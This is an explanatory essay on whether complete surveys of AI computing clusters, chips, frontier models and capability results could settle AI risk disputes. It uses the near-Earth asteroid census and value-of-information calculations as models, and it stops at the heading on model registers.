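# AI risk questions that a cheap, complete survey could settle

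## What it takes to settle a risk question by counting

Some disagreements about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concern things that someone could, in principle, list completely: the computing sites large enough to train the most capable systems, the chips inside them, the systems themselves, and the test results that developers publish about dangerous abilities. Some people who study AI risk want this list made first, because so much of the argument rests on guesses about quantities. Others think that counting can't answer the decisive questions, such as what a system will do once nobody can correct it. Still others think the answers are not valuable enough to justify forcing companies to report.

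Suppose a group of governments considers a treaty forbidding training runs above a certain size. Whether the treaty would hold depends partly on how many sites in the world could host such a run and who controls them. One adviser thinks there are about twenty, all belonging to well-known companies and governments. Another suspects there are ten more that nobody has announced. The advisers could agree about ethics and how AI systems work and still disagree about the number of sites. A complete list would settle their disagreement, but it is harder to say whether anyone could compile one and how they would know it was complete.

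A census is an attempt to list every member of a defined population. Its coverage is the share of the population on the list, and its undercount is the members it misses. Coverage can be measured by number or by weight. A list of only half the world's AI computing sites might still account for nine-tenths of the computing power, if the missing sites are small. Sampling means examining some of the members and extrapolating to a total. This is cheap and often good enough to show how many members there are, but it gives no location or owner for any member outside the sample. A poll of experts is even further from a census, since it collects opinions about the total without examining any members. For the treaty, a sample that put the number of sites at thirty, give or take three, would be some help, but inspectors would still not know where to find the sites outside the sample.

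An AI chip is a processor designed for the enormous numbers of simple calculations needed to train and run AI models. A computing cluster is a group of these chips connected to work on one training run or one service. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, at 8-bit precision (a coarse number format that speeds up AI work). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second, so 100,000 of them running for 100 days at 40% of that rate would perform about 7 × 10^26. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the set of frontier models changes as developers train better ones.

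### The asteroid survey

Astronomers have already run a largely successful census of this kind for one catastrophic risk, the impact of an asteroid or comet. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (Mainzer, Grav and colleagues, 2011) defines a near-Earth object as an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. In the 1980s Luis and Walter Alvarez suggested that one had wiped out the dinosaurs. By the 1990s, research indicated that a body only 1.5 to 2 km across could damage the world's food supply for several years, according to the National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*.

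Nobody knew whether such a body was on its way. Astronomers had an average rate of impacts and a rough estimate of the population. In 1990 they thought that about 2,000 near-Earth asteroids were larger than 1 km. By 1998 they had found only about 200, or about 20% of the total reported in Astronomy (2025).

The search was called Spaceguard. Alan Harris, an asteroid researcher, recounted its history in a *Nature* commentary that the NASA scientist David Morrison (2008) reprinted in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency*. A working group that NASA sponsored in 1991 explicitly wanted a census of the large asteroids rather than a sample. NASA was slow to act on this, but in 1998 it committed to finding 90% of those over 1 km within ten years. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, explains why a census was needed. Average deaths per year mean little for a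 hazard that kills nobody in almost every year. It is more useful to know when and where the next large impact will come, and for that astronomers have to find each asteroid and compute its orbit.

The work was fairly routine. Telescopes with mirrors about a metre across photographed the sky, software picked out whatever moved, and a single night's images could be enough to calculate a first orbit. Amateur astronomers did much of the follow-up, and anyone could read the catalogues.

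Coverage rose fastest for the largest bodies. The 2004 column below gives Morrison's figures from about halfway through the survey. In the last column, the top row gives Harris's 2008 judgement, and the other two rows give percentages calculated from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

| Diameter | What an impact could do | Coverage about 2004 | Later coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
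| about 10 km and over | mass extinction | complete | almost certainly complete (2008) |
| over 1 km | global climate disruption, perhaps billions of deaths | nearly 60% | about 95%: 874 found, some 50 left (2025) |
| over 140 m | destruction of a city or region | under 1% of all dangerous bodies below 1 km | about 45%: 11,373 found, some 14,000 left (2025) |

In June 2008, with the ten years nearly up, Harris counted 742 known bodies over 1 km out of an estimated 940. That was 79%, short of the target by number, but those bodies accounted for more than 90% of the risk. That same month, NASA's Lindley Johnson put coverage at 86% using practically the same list, because he assumed a smaller total. In 2005, Congress had set a separate target for smaller bodies of finding 90% of everything over 140 m by 2020. NASA missed it by a wide margin, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's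 *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

*How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk before and after the survey. The estimated chance of a collision with an asteroid 10 km or more across fell from about 1 in 1.5 million per century to about 1 in 150 million. For asteroids between 1 and 10 km across, it fell from 1 in 5,000 per century to 1 in 120,000.

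Newberry calls the 1 in 150 million the chance of human extinction, but it is comparable with the earlier figure only as a chance of collision. The same paper assumes only that such a collision has "at least a 1% chance" of ending humanity. The survey lowered the estimated chance of a collision a hundredfold but did not measure how deadly one would be. The figures also cover only asteroids. Newberry puts the chance of a catastrophic comet impact at about 1 in 120,000 per century, the same as the chance from the asteroids still unlisted, and comets are much harder to find because they spend most of their time far from the Sun. Among impacts large enough to cause human extinction, comets may even pose the larger share of the risk. The census was never meant to include comets, so leaving them out was not an undercount, but it means the census settled a question only about asteroids.

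### Where the fall in risk came from

The estimate fell because people learned more, not because anyone deflected an asteroid that was going to hit the Earth. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, the small moon of a larger asteroid, and shifted its orbit, but that was a test. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that no means of deflecting a threatening asteroid was yet available.

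David Tholen, an astronomer at the University of Hawaii, concluded from this that the survey had not reduced the risk at all. If no large asteroid is on a collision course then the risk is zero and always was. Morrison (2004), in *NEO News (01/15/04) Risk Reduction*, set out the replies, and Harris's is the one that shows how the arithmetic works. Any given asteroid either will or will not hit the Earth in the next century. Until somebody finds it and works out its orbit, it carries the same small probability as every other undiscovered body of its size, and the remaining risk is

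(probability per undiscovered body) × (number of bodies still undiscovered).

Finding a body and ruling out an impact reduces the second term by one without changing the first. Finding 95% of a population should therefore cut its estimated risk by a factor of 20, and Newberry's figures above for the 1–10 km bodies fall by a similar factor of 24. Tholen is right about the rocks themselves, but a government deciding whether to build a deflection system has to rely on the estimate, which fell a great deal.

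Some of the learning came from better knowledge of the population as a whole rather than from the list, and Morrison separated out that part in 2004. Astronomers had lowered their estimate of the number of bodies over 1 km from about 2,000 to about 1,000, and they had come to think that a global catastrophe needed a body nearer 2 km than 1.5 km across. Together these changes raised the estimated average interval between civilization-threatening impacts from half a million years to about two million, before anyone subtracted the asteroids known to pose no threat. For bodies below 1 km, Harris argued in 2008 that two-thirds of the previously assumed risk had disappeared "without even looking at the sky", because there turned out to be fewer such bodies than a 2003 NASA study had supposed. The effect of listing is clearest for the largest bodies, where the earlier risk figure came from the record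 of past impacts and the later one from having found, in all likelihood, all of them.

Across all sizes, expected deaths fell from more than 1,000 a year to 91, according to a 2010 National Research Council report that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2013) quotes.

A sample can thus move an estimate a long way, but it can also move it in the wrong direction, as the mid-size asteroids show. In 2010 and 2011 a NASA space telescope called WISE scanned the whole sky in infrared light, which picks up dark asteroids that ordinary telescopes tend to miss. *NASA Space Telescope Finds Fewer Asteroids Near Earth* (2011), a press release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reported that the estimated number of asteroids between 100 m and 1 km had fallen from about 35,000 to 19,500. Although the press release used the word "census", the survey was a sample. Amy Mainzer, who led the work,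 likened it to polling a small group of people to draw conclusions about a country. She and her colleagues extrapolated from 428 detections to a total of 20,500 asteroids over 100 m, give or take 3,000.

Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, put the same total at about 30,000. They took the asteroids' brightness from more than 15,000 detections by a ground-based survey and used the infrared data only to convert brightness into size. Their total reverses more than half of the 2011 cut and differs from the 2011 figure by over three times the stated margin of error. They also argue that the earlier team's conversion was unsound because it treated the spread of reflectivity among asteroids of equal size as the spread among asteroids of equal brightness. According to them, this alone can make the numbers wrong by a factor of about two.

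A list does not vary in this way, but its estimated coverage does, because calculating coverage requires an estimate of the total. NASA had found 11,373 asteroids over 140 m by August 2025. That list would be 86% complete if the total were 13,200, as Mainzer and colleagues estimated, 57% complete if it were 20,000, as Nesvorný and colleagues estimated, and 45% complete if it were about 25,400, NASA's own estimate. The 11,373 orbits are equally useful whichever total is right, but how much reassurance to take from them depends on the total.

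### What it cost

The early survey was cheap. In 2005, Morrison put NASA's spending at about $3 million a year, not counting volunteers' time and in-kind contributions. Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019) lists the budgets from 2008 on. Ten years at Morrison's rate plus Dreier's figures come to about $51 million by 2011. That year, JPL reported that 911 of an estimated 981 bodies over 1 km had been found. The total reaches about $71 million by 2012, which agrees with the $70 million that Newberry gives for the programme as of 2013.

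Newberry's cost-effectiveness calculation uses a later total of $600 million, based on Dreier, which looks too high for detection alone. Dreier's totals include about $160 million through 2019 for DART, the spacecraft that hit Dimorphos. Without DART, spending on the search through 2019 comes to roughly $350 million, and much of that went toward finding asteroids too small to threaten civilization.

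Further surveys would probably save fewer lives per dollar. Newberry estimates that the past survey cost $31,600 per expected life saved, and that a further $1.2 billion search for the remaining bodies between 1 and 10 km would cost $75,000 per expected life saved. The first figure assumes only a 1-in-20 chance that a warning would avert the deaths, while the second omits that factor. Including it raises the cost of the further search to about $1.5 million per life. Harris reached a similar number for surveys of smaller asteroids in a 2012 talk that Open Philanthropy cites. Roughly a billion dollars over 16 years would reduce expected deaths from 64 a year to 33, at about $2 million per death avoided. NASA is going ahead with a search of this kind anyway. Its next infrared survey telescope, NEO Surveyor, has a budget of $1.6 billion and a launch date of 2028. Whether such a search is worth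 the money depends on what people would do differently with the results, and value-of-information calculations are a way to work that out.

### The conditions that made it work

To settle a risk question by counting, the population must be not only finite but small enough to survey. The number of known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes passed 40,000 in November 2025 (EarthSky, *Tally of near-Earth asteroids passes 40,000*, 2025), and JPL estimated in 2011 that more than a million small ones that could still do damage were unknown. Spaceguard succeeded because its planners limited the search to asteroids larger than 1 km, which left about a thousand to find and included most of the danger.

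The survey also needed a clear rule for which objects to count. Measurement can settle whether an orbit comes within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The 1 km cut-off is harder to apply because most telescopes record brightness, and astronomers must infer size from it. JPL counted 911 known bodies over 1 km in 2011, but NASA counted 874 in 2025, after fourteen more years of searching. The count probably fell because sizes were revised. Nesvorný and colleagues note that corrections to recorded brightness removed 49 known objects from roughly this class between October 2022 and March 2023 alone.

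Asteroids can be very hard to see. Astronomers discovered one, between 60 and 130 m across, on the day in July 2019 when it passed well inside the Moon's orbit. But asteroids don't respond to being searched for, so more telescope time finds more of them, and astronomers can model how the ones they have missed differ from the ones they have found, such as by being darker or smaller. When a survey counts things whose owners want to stay off the list, more effort doesn't reliably improve coverage.

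The population must also change slowly enough for the list to stay current. Near-Earth objects stay on their orbits for between a million and a hundred million years, according to figures that Mainzer and colleagues cite, and astronomers can usually project those orbits a century or two ahead, so an entry from 1998 is still good. If a population doubles every year, a list that was complete in January covers only half of it by the end of December, even if nobody has hidden anything.

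Someone also had a decision to make based on the asteroid survey's results. Morrison (2005) justified the survey by arguing that, with decades of warning, engineers could in principle deflect a threatening asteroid and avoid the disaster entirely. If they could not, the list would still have helped with evacuation and food stocks, but it would have mattered much less.

Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards. The four AI populations compare with the asteroids roughly as follows.

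| | Finite | Clear definition | Hard to hide | Slow to change | Decision waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters | yes | mostly, given a size cut-off and a rule for linked sites | mostly, since they need buildings and a great deal of power | no | yes: where to inspect, what a limit on training would cover |
| AI chips | yes, in the millions | yes | no, since they are small and easy to ship | no | yes: how to set and enforce export controls |
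| Frontier models | yes, though copies are not practical to count | partly, since versions shade into one another | released models yes, internal ones no | no | yes: whose models need outside checks |
| Dangerous capabilities | published thresholds and results yes, the abilities themselves no | poor, since developers draw their thresholds differently | no, since results can stay unpublished | no | yes: whether to release a model, and with what safeguards |

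Every row fails on speed of change, so an AI census would have to run continuously, whereas the asteroid catalogue needs only additions and corrections. The rows also share a difficulty that the columns leave out, which is that listing something may not show whether it is dangerous. Once astronomers have an asteroid's orbit, they know nearly everything they wanted to know about it, namely whether it will hit. An entry for a computing cluster gives its owner, its location and its size in H100-equivalents. That is enough for the two advisers arguing over the treaty, but someone who wants to know whether the model in training there is dangerous would learn only where to look.

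## How to work out what a count is worth

Knowing where to look is useful only to someone who would act differently as a result. Doctors follow this rule when they decline to order a test whose result would not change the treatment. In *Value of information four examples*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Vaniver describes looking up whether to get a blood test for Lyme disease after a tick bite. The advice was not to get tested unless symptoms appeared within 30 days. Such tests sometimes give false positives, so a patient without symptoms might do best to skip treatment even after a positive result, in which case the test would not affect treatment.

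A count of AI chips or clusters likewise has decision value only if somebody is choosing between actions and at least one possible result would change their choice. The value of information is how much better the decision turns out, on average, if they learn the result before choosing.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied statistical decision theory*, worked out how to calculate the value of both perfect information and imperfect information from a sample. *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with inventing "information value theory" in 1966, but the main quantities were already in Raiffa and Schlaifer's book. Oldham, in *A Value for Information*, a CIA paper released in 1996, proposed a way to decide whether the United States would gain more from knowing the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or the exact number of Soviet anti-missile interceptors.

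### A worked example

Suppose a government suspects that a rival has built up a hidden stock of AI chips in breach of export controls. Stricter enforcement would cost 100 (in millions of dollars, say). It would avert a loss of 400 if the hidden stock is large and achieve nothing if it is small. The government puts the probability of a large stock at 0.3. All these numbers are invented. The values of the two choices, relative to doing nothing, are as follows.

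| | Stock is large (0.3) | Stock is small (0.7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce | 400 − 100 = 300 | −100 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no further information the government should enforce, since 20 is better than 0, even though it will waste its money seven times in ten. If it could learn the size of the stock first, it would enforce only when the stock was large. That is worth 0.3 × 300 = 90 on average, so learning the truth is worth 90 − 20 = 70. In general, the value of perfect information is

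E[max over actions of U(action, state)] − max over actions of E[U(action, state)].

Here U is the value of an outcome, the state is the unknown fact (the size of the stock), and E is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the government learns the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second, it has to pick one action without knowing the state. If its rival doesn't react to the government learning the state, the difference is never negative, because the government can always ignore what it learns.

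No real survey is perfect. Suppose one is available that detects a large stock 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when the stock is small. The formula becomes

E over results[max over actions of E(U(action, state) given the result)] − max over actions of E[U(action, state)].

The government now updates its probability of a large stock after seeing the survey result, then picks the best action. The survey detects a large stock 24% of the time and gives a false alarm 7% of the time, so an alarm comes up 31% of the time. After an alarm, the probability of a large stock rises to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77, and enforcement is clearly worthwhile. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to 0.06 / 0.69, or about 0.09. Enforcement would then lose 65 on average, so the government does nothing. Enforcing only after an alarm is worth 0.24 × 300 − 0.07 × 100 = 65. Without the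 survey, the government's best choice was worth 20, so the survey is worth 45.

There is a quicker way to calculate the 45. According to EA Forum's *Value of information*, the value depends on how likely the information is to change the decision and how much the change improves it. The government was going to enforce anyway, so an alarm changes nothing. In the 69% of cases where the survey raises no alarm, the government avoids an average loss of 65, so the survey is worth 0.69 × 65, or about 45.

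If the government's initial probability had been 0.9 instead of 0.3, perfect information would be worth only 10, because it would change the decision only one time in ten. The survey would be worth nothing, because it could not change the decision. Even if it raised no alarm, the probability would fall only to 0.67, and enforcement is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 0.25 (the cost of 100 divided by the loss of 400).

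| Probability of a large stock | Best action without a survey | Value of perfect information | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | do nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 0.10 | do nothing | 30 | 15 |
| 0.25 | either | 75 | 52.5 |
| 0.30 | enforce | 70 | 45 |
| 0.50 | enforce | 50 | 15 |
| 0.90 | enforce | 10 | 0 |

Both values peak at 0.25, where the government has no reason to prefer either action. A commenter on Vaniver's essay derived a similar rule for quantities that vary continuously, such as a number of chips. Suppose the difference in worth between two options follows a bell curve. Perfect information is worth about 0.4 standard deviations of that difference if the options look equally good, but only about 0.08 if one looks better by a full standard deviation.

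### More information, more value?

A small amount of evidence can provide most of the value of complete information. Vaniver gives the example of a friend who sticks gum to one side of a coin and offers a bet that costs $12 and pays $24 if the coin lands gum down. Someone who considers every possible bias equally likely should pay up to $3 to learn the exact bias, and up to $2 to watch a single flip before deciding. One flip therefore provides two-thirds of the value of knowing the exact bias. This is a reason to prefer sampling to a full census when the decision depends only on a total.

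In other cases a little evidence is worthless. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) credits Radner and Stiglitz (1984) with the observation that information need not have diminishing returns. The enforcement example shows this at a starting probability of 0.9. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, the survey has no value until it detects about 97% of large stocks, because below that level a negative result isn't reassuring enough to justify calling off enforcement. Its value then rises to 9 at perfect detection. A census meant to reassure a worried government may therefore be worth nothing until it is nearly complete.

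A count can be worth little even when the stakes are high. Vaniver reports a study by Kleinmuntz and Willis of whether the US Department of Homeland Security should pay for detailed terrorism assessments of infrastructure sites in California. They asked experts for quick ratings of each site, then calculated how much a detailed assessment would be worth. The worst attack in their data would have cost $6 billion, but the most valuable assessment of a single site was worth $1.1 million. At most sites, the quick ratings already made it obvious whether to spend money on protection.

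Vaniver adds that for sites where the decision was close, the value of learning more was "necessarily small". This is true only if little uncertainty remains. In the table above, information is worth the most for the closest decision.

Kleinmuntz and Willis also considered a case in which the department could not protect a site without first assessing it in detail. The maximum value then rose to $840 million, mostly because it now included the value of the protection itself. Similarly, if a treaty allowed inspections only at declared sites, a list of sites could look very valuable, but much of that value would come from the rule that made the list a precondition for inspections.

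### Asteroids, nuclear war and a $2 billion answer

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the method to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), events that could seriously harm or destroy civilization. The standard formula requires a dollar value for avoiding such an event, and published estimates run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett instead ranked protective measures by how much each dollar spent on them reduces the annual probability of catastrophe. Research can change which measure a funder chooses. Its value is the most that could be added to the cost of the measure chosen with the research before that measure's risk reduction per dollar fell to that of the measure chosen without it.

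His example has three risks: asteroids that are easy to see with telescopes, dark comet-like objects that are often missed, and nuclear war. For visible asteroids, he assumed that surveys had found 85% of those over 1 km and ruled out an impact from them, which left an annual risk of about 1 in 2 million. The risk from dark objects could be anything from zero to about 1 in 75,000, before a further allowance for error. For nuclear war, he took 1 in 10,000 as the most likely annual figure and 1 in 1,000 as the highest.

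Barrett compared two measures. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years and would help only against visible asteroids. A year's food for 7 billion people would cost $1.8 trillion and would help people survive any of the three catastrophes. He assumed that each measure cuts the risks it applies to by between 10% and 90%, with every value equally likely. He then drew 10,000 sets of values at random and worked out the best buy for each set.

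| | Leaving out nuclear war | Including nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in annual risk per dollar, deflection | 4 × 10^−17 | 4 × 10^−17 |
| Fall in annual risk per dollar, food | 2 × 10^−18 | 1 × 10^−16 |
| Chance that food is the better buy | 0.1% | 80% |
| Value of perfect information | $400 million | $2 billion |

Including nuclear war in the analysis reverses the choice of measure and makes research five times as valuable, even though the information about asteroids is unchanged. The value of a count also depends on which decisions and other risks the analyst includes.

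The $400 million figure looks unreliable because it depends on only about ten of the 10,000 draws, the 0.1% in which food was more cost-effective than deflection. In those draws, the research would lead the funder to switch to a $1.8 trillion programme, which is so expensive that it would need to be only about 20% more cost-effective than deflection, on average, to produce the whole $400 million. The $2 billion figure is more reliable because it comes from the 20% of draws in which deflection beat food.

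Barrett calls the models "notional" and lists their limitations himself. They treat the risks as independent, classify each event as either a global catastrophe or not, and leave out budgets and timing. They also assume a single funder who wants to reduce catastrophic risk at the lowest cost, and no such funder exists. This problem is serious for AI too, because a census of chips would inform many governments and companies with different aims, and some might use it to catch up with their rivals. The dollar figures are for perfect information, so they are upper limits on the value of research and don't estimate what a particular study would achieve.

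### Moving a belief and improving a decision

The value of information is different from how much it changes people's minds. Newberry reports a hundredfold fall in the estimated chance of a 10 km impact. The fall was a huge shift in belief, but its value for decisions depended on what governments would have done otherwise.

Statisticians often measure the shift in belief as mutual information, the average amount by which a result reduces uncertainty, in bits. Decision value depends on consequences as well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. The two measures can come apart completely, as the enforcement example shows:

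- At a starting probability of 0.9, the survey moves the government to 0.99 or 0.67. This is about 0.145 bits of information and is worth nothing, because the government enforces either way.
- At a starting probability of 0.25, a much weaker survey might move it to 0.3 or 0.2 with equal chance. This is only about 0.01 bits, but it is worth 10, because the government now enforces in one case and not in the other.

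The first survey provides fifteen times as much information as the second. Forecasting studies of AI risk have mostly measured shifts in belief, so a question that ranks high in them might still not be worth paying to answer.

A survey can also measure the wrong quantity. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for organizations choosing which AI projects to try out, gives the example of a shadow run, in which the AI system works in the background without affecting the business. Such a run reveals the system's errors but not how much money it would make, so it has no value for estimating profit. It may still be worth funding to learn about risk.

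Most counts fall in between, because they settle only one of several unknowns. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the value of learning a single unknown exactly the "expected value of partial perfect information", and this is the right upper limit on what a census can be worth. Suppose the loss of 400 in the enforcement example is an average of two equally likely outcomes. A rival with a large stock either uses it to train a dangerous system, causing a loss of 800, or does no harm.

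| Probability of a large stock | Learning only the size | Learning only the intended use | Learning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 50 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50 | 55 |

If the government puts the probability of a large stock at 0.3, the countable question is more valuable. At 0.9 it is already fairly sure that the stock is large, so it should spend its money on finding out what the chips are for. People who disagree about whether to count first may therefore agree about what counting can do and differ only in how confident they already are about the numbers. The values in each row also don't add up (70 and 50 make 120, but both answers together are worth 85), so funders can't value each question separately and add the results.

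### Cost, delay and stale answers

A survey worth 45 is a good buy at 10 but not at 50. Health economists call the difference between value and cost the expected net benefit of sampling. Vervaart's *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* gives a general procedure for computing it when some patients' outcomes are still unknown.

A count's value is best measured against the next-best source of information, since a decision-maker without a census usually has other information to use. Official valuations of population censuses make this comparison. Britain's Office for National Statistics (2022) estimated the measurable benefits of the 2011 census at £500 million a year. New Zealand's statistics agency reported five dollars of benefit for every dollar spent, later reduced to four, and Australia's reported six. All three agencies were valuing their own work, so their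 figures are probably biased upward.

South Africa weighed the costs and benefits of a census before deciding whether to hold one. Spencer, May and colleagues (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis for a Quinquennial Census*, describe the choice between holding a census in 2016, at a cost of at least 3 billion rand (about $420 million at their exchange rate), and updating the 2011 figures using births, deaths and migration. They focused on one important use of the data, dividing national revenue among provinces and municipalities. From the errors in past estimates, they predicted how much money would be misallocated without a new count. With this evidence, the government decided not to hold the census and to improve the estimates instead. The analysis left out many other uses of a census, and Spencer and colleagues warn that a partial analysis can do more harm than good if readers take it for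 a complete one.

Timing also mattered. South Africa was going to hold a census in 2021 anyway, so the 2016 results would have been useful mainly from 2017 to 2021.

Waiting for an answer reduces the benefit of having it. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, a paper on drug regulation, uses the example of a hypothetical trial that takes two years to report. Better evidence saves 435.5 years of healthy life among the 5,000 patients treated afterwards, but the delay loses 127.4, so the net gain is 308.1.

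In the enforcement example, suppose the costs and benefits of enforcement fall evenly over four years and the survey takes up the first of them. A government that waits for the result gets three-quarters of 65, or about 49. It could have had 20 by enforcing at once, so the survey's value drops from 45 to about 29. If the government can enforce while the survey runs and stop if there is no alarm, the value is about 34. Delay reduces a survey's value less when the interim action is easy to reverse.

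Answers also go out of date. In *Why Most Clinical Research Is Not Useful*, John Ioannidis recalls starting a review in 1993 of the HIV drug zidovudine used on its own. The question was still important when a journal accepted the paper in late 1994, but by the time it was published in mid-1995, much better drug combinations had appeared and the answer had no value.

Whether an answer is worth looking for can depend on how long it will be used. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* considers a trial of alcohol programmes for HIV patients in East Africa. Perfect information was worth up to $14.8 million if the programme would run for 20 years, but nothing if it would run for only 5 or 10 years, whatever dollar value within the region's recommended range was placed on a year of healthy life.

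A survey's value to a decision can fall faster than its accuracy. Suppose that each year there is an even chance that events overtake the chip survey, perhaps because the rival moves its stock or buys more, and that the probability of a large stock then returns to 0.3. The survey is worth 45 when fresh, about 16 after one year and less than 1 after two. After three years it should no longer affect the government's decision. If the government faced the same decision every year for five years, a single survey at the start would be worth about 61 in total, and a new one every year would be worth 225. When things change this fast, a cheap survey that can be repeated may be better value than a thorough one that is too expensive to run twice.

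### Probabilities that nobody has

One objection is that real governments cannot know that the probability is 0.3 or that the loss is 400, and that a formula based on guesses produces only another guess, however precise it looks. Statisticians have made a similar complaint about putting prices on official data. Spencer and colleagues quote a 1985 warning from the US National Research Council that this leads to "guesswork and arbitrary assumptions that obscure, rather than clarify, the analysis".

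When some of the numbers are doubtful, the usual approach is sensitivity analysis, which means changing them and checking whether the recommendation changes. If the chip survey costs 10, it is worth buying when the probability of a large stock is between about 0.08 and 0.53. The government only needs to know whether the probability falls in that range. An adviser who says 0.1 and another who says 0.5 disagree about whether to enforce, but the survey is worth 15 to each of them, so both should want it. An adviser who says 0.9 would still refuse to pay, but the disagreement would then be about whether the probability is above about 0.53.

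Analysts can also work backwards to a break-even point. *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection*, from the Darden School of Business, describes how Asa Palley and colleagues used a decision tree with more than 200 branches to assess two telescopes that would search for asteroids. The value placed on a human life mattered most. They left that number open and reported that the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile was worth its estimated $700 million if a life is worth more than $1.18 million. Adding the space telescope NEO Surveyor, at $800 million, made sense above $3 million. NASA's budget for NEO Surveyor is now twice that, which would raise the second threshold to about $6 million if the benefits stayed the same. The US road safety agency values a life at about $14.2 million, so adding NEO Surveyor would still make sense despite the error in its estimated cost.

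Sometimes a recommendation holds under such varied assumptions that more information about the risk would be of little use. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified, even with no weight on future generations. If he is right, a better estimate of the risk would rarely change the decision to spend that much, though it could change how much more to spend. Finding out which measures work would probably be more useful, since the case for spending depends on how effectively it reduces the risk.

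Sensitivity analysis only varies the numbers in a model somebody has already written down. Vaniver points out that the method suits "small worlds", where the analyst can list every option and outcome in advance, and recommends using it after the background research is done, to choose between further studies. A government deciding how many inspectors to send to large computing sites can come close to making such a list. But when it is considering what to do about a kind of AI system that nobody has built yet, it can't, and varying its probabilities won't reveal the possibilities it has missed.

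## The case for counting first

Governments deciding what to do about AI often lack facts that somebody else already has. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) complained in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and that the companies could only guess at what their competitors had built. With a complete list of large models or computing sites, a regulator would at least know whom to ask.

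People who want to count first argue that most other measures depend on a complete count. A regulator can't enforce safety tests on a developer it has never heard of, and two countries can't verify a limit on training without knowing where training could happen. Bad guesses also do harm, and in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the example of the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength put American leaders under pressure to build more missiles. They think openness about computing power could prevent a similar scare over AI, but that in some cases it could speed up a race instead.

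### Why start with computing power

Developing a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Sastry and colleagues single out computing power because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because it comes from few suppliers. They also think regulating models only once they are in use would be too late. A single copy of a trained model runs on fairly little hardware, and anyone who obtains its parameters can make more copies.

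Training is much harder to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. The largest sites have become easier to spot as they have grown. In 2024 the biggest AI supercomputers used dozens of megawatts, and in July 2025 Meta announced a one-gigawatt data centre on a site almost the size of Manhattan. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with satellite images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that the announcements did not always match what was on the ground. Satellite images can therefore be used to check what companies declare about their buildings.

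Chips are harder to count because satellites can't see indoors. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both worked on the 2024 paper, argued later that year that images reveal little about the number or type of chips at a site. FAS accepts that images can't show the chips but thinks they still allow a broad estimate of a site's capacity. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre also doesn't reveal which models run there.

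Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people can't use the same computing capacity at once. This isn't true of an algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A census could record one location and one owner for each chip at any given time, but the owner is often not the user, because developers rent chips over the internet. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that more than a third of the computing power available to China is in other countries. A list of owners would miss this unless cloud companies also reported their customers, as Sastry and colleagues proposed.

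Chips are also easier to measure than the talent of a company's researchers, but the measurements have become less comparable as manufacturers design chips for narrower purposes. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market to satisfy American export rules. It does only about 15% as much arithmetic as the H200, but it moves data to and from memory quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running models that are already trained. A count in H100-equivalents therefore greatly understates how useful a large stock of H20s is.

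The supply of advanced chips is still concentrated in a few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They conclude that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to its data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. The main change since 2024 is in China, where ChinaTalk lists a dozen companies selling AI chips of their own design, none of which would appear in Nvidia's sales records.

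### Registers of large models

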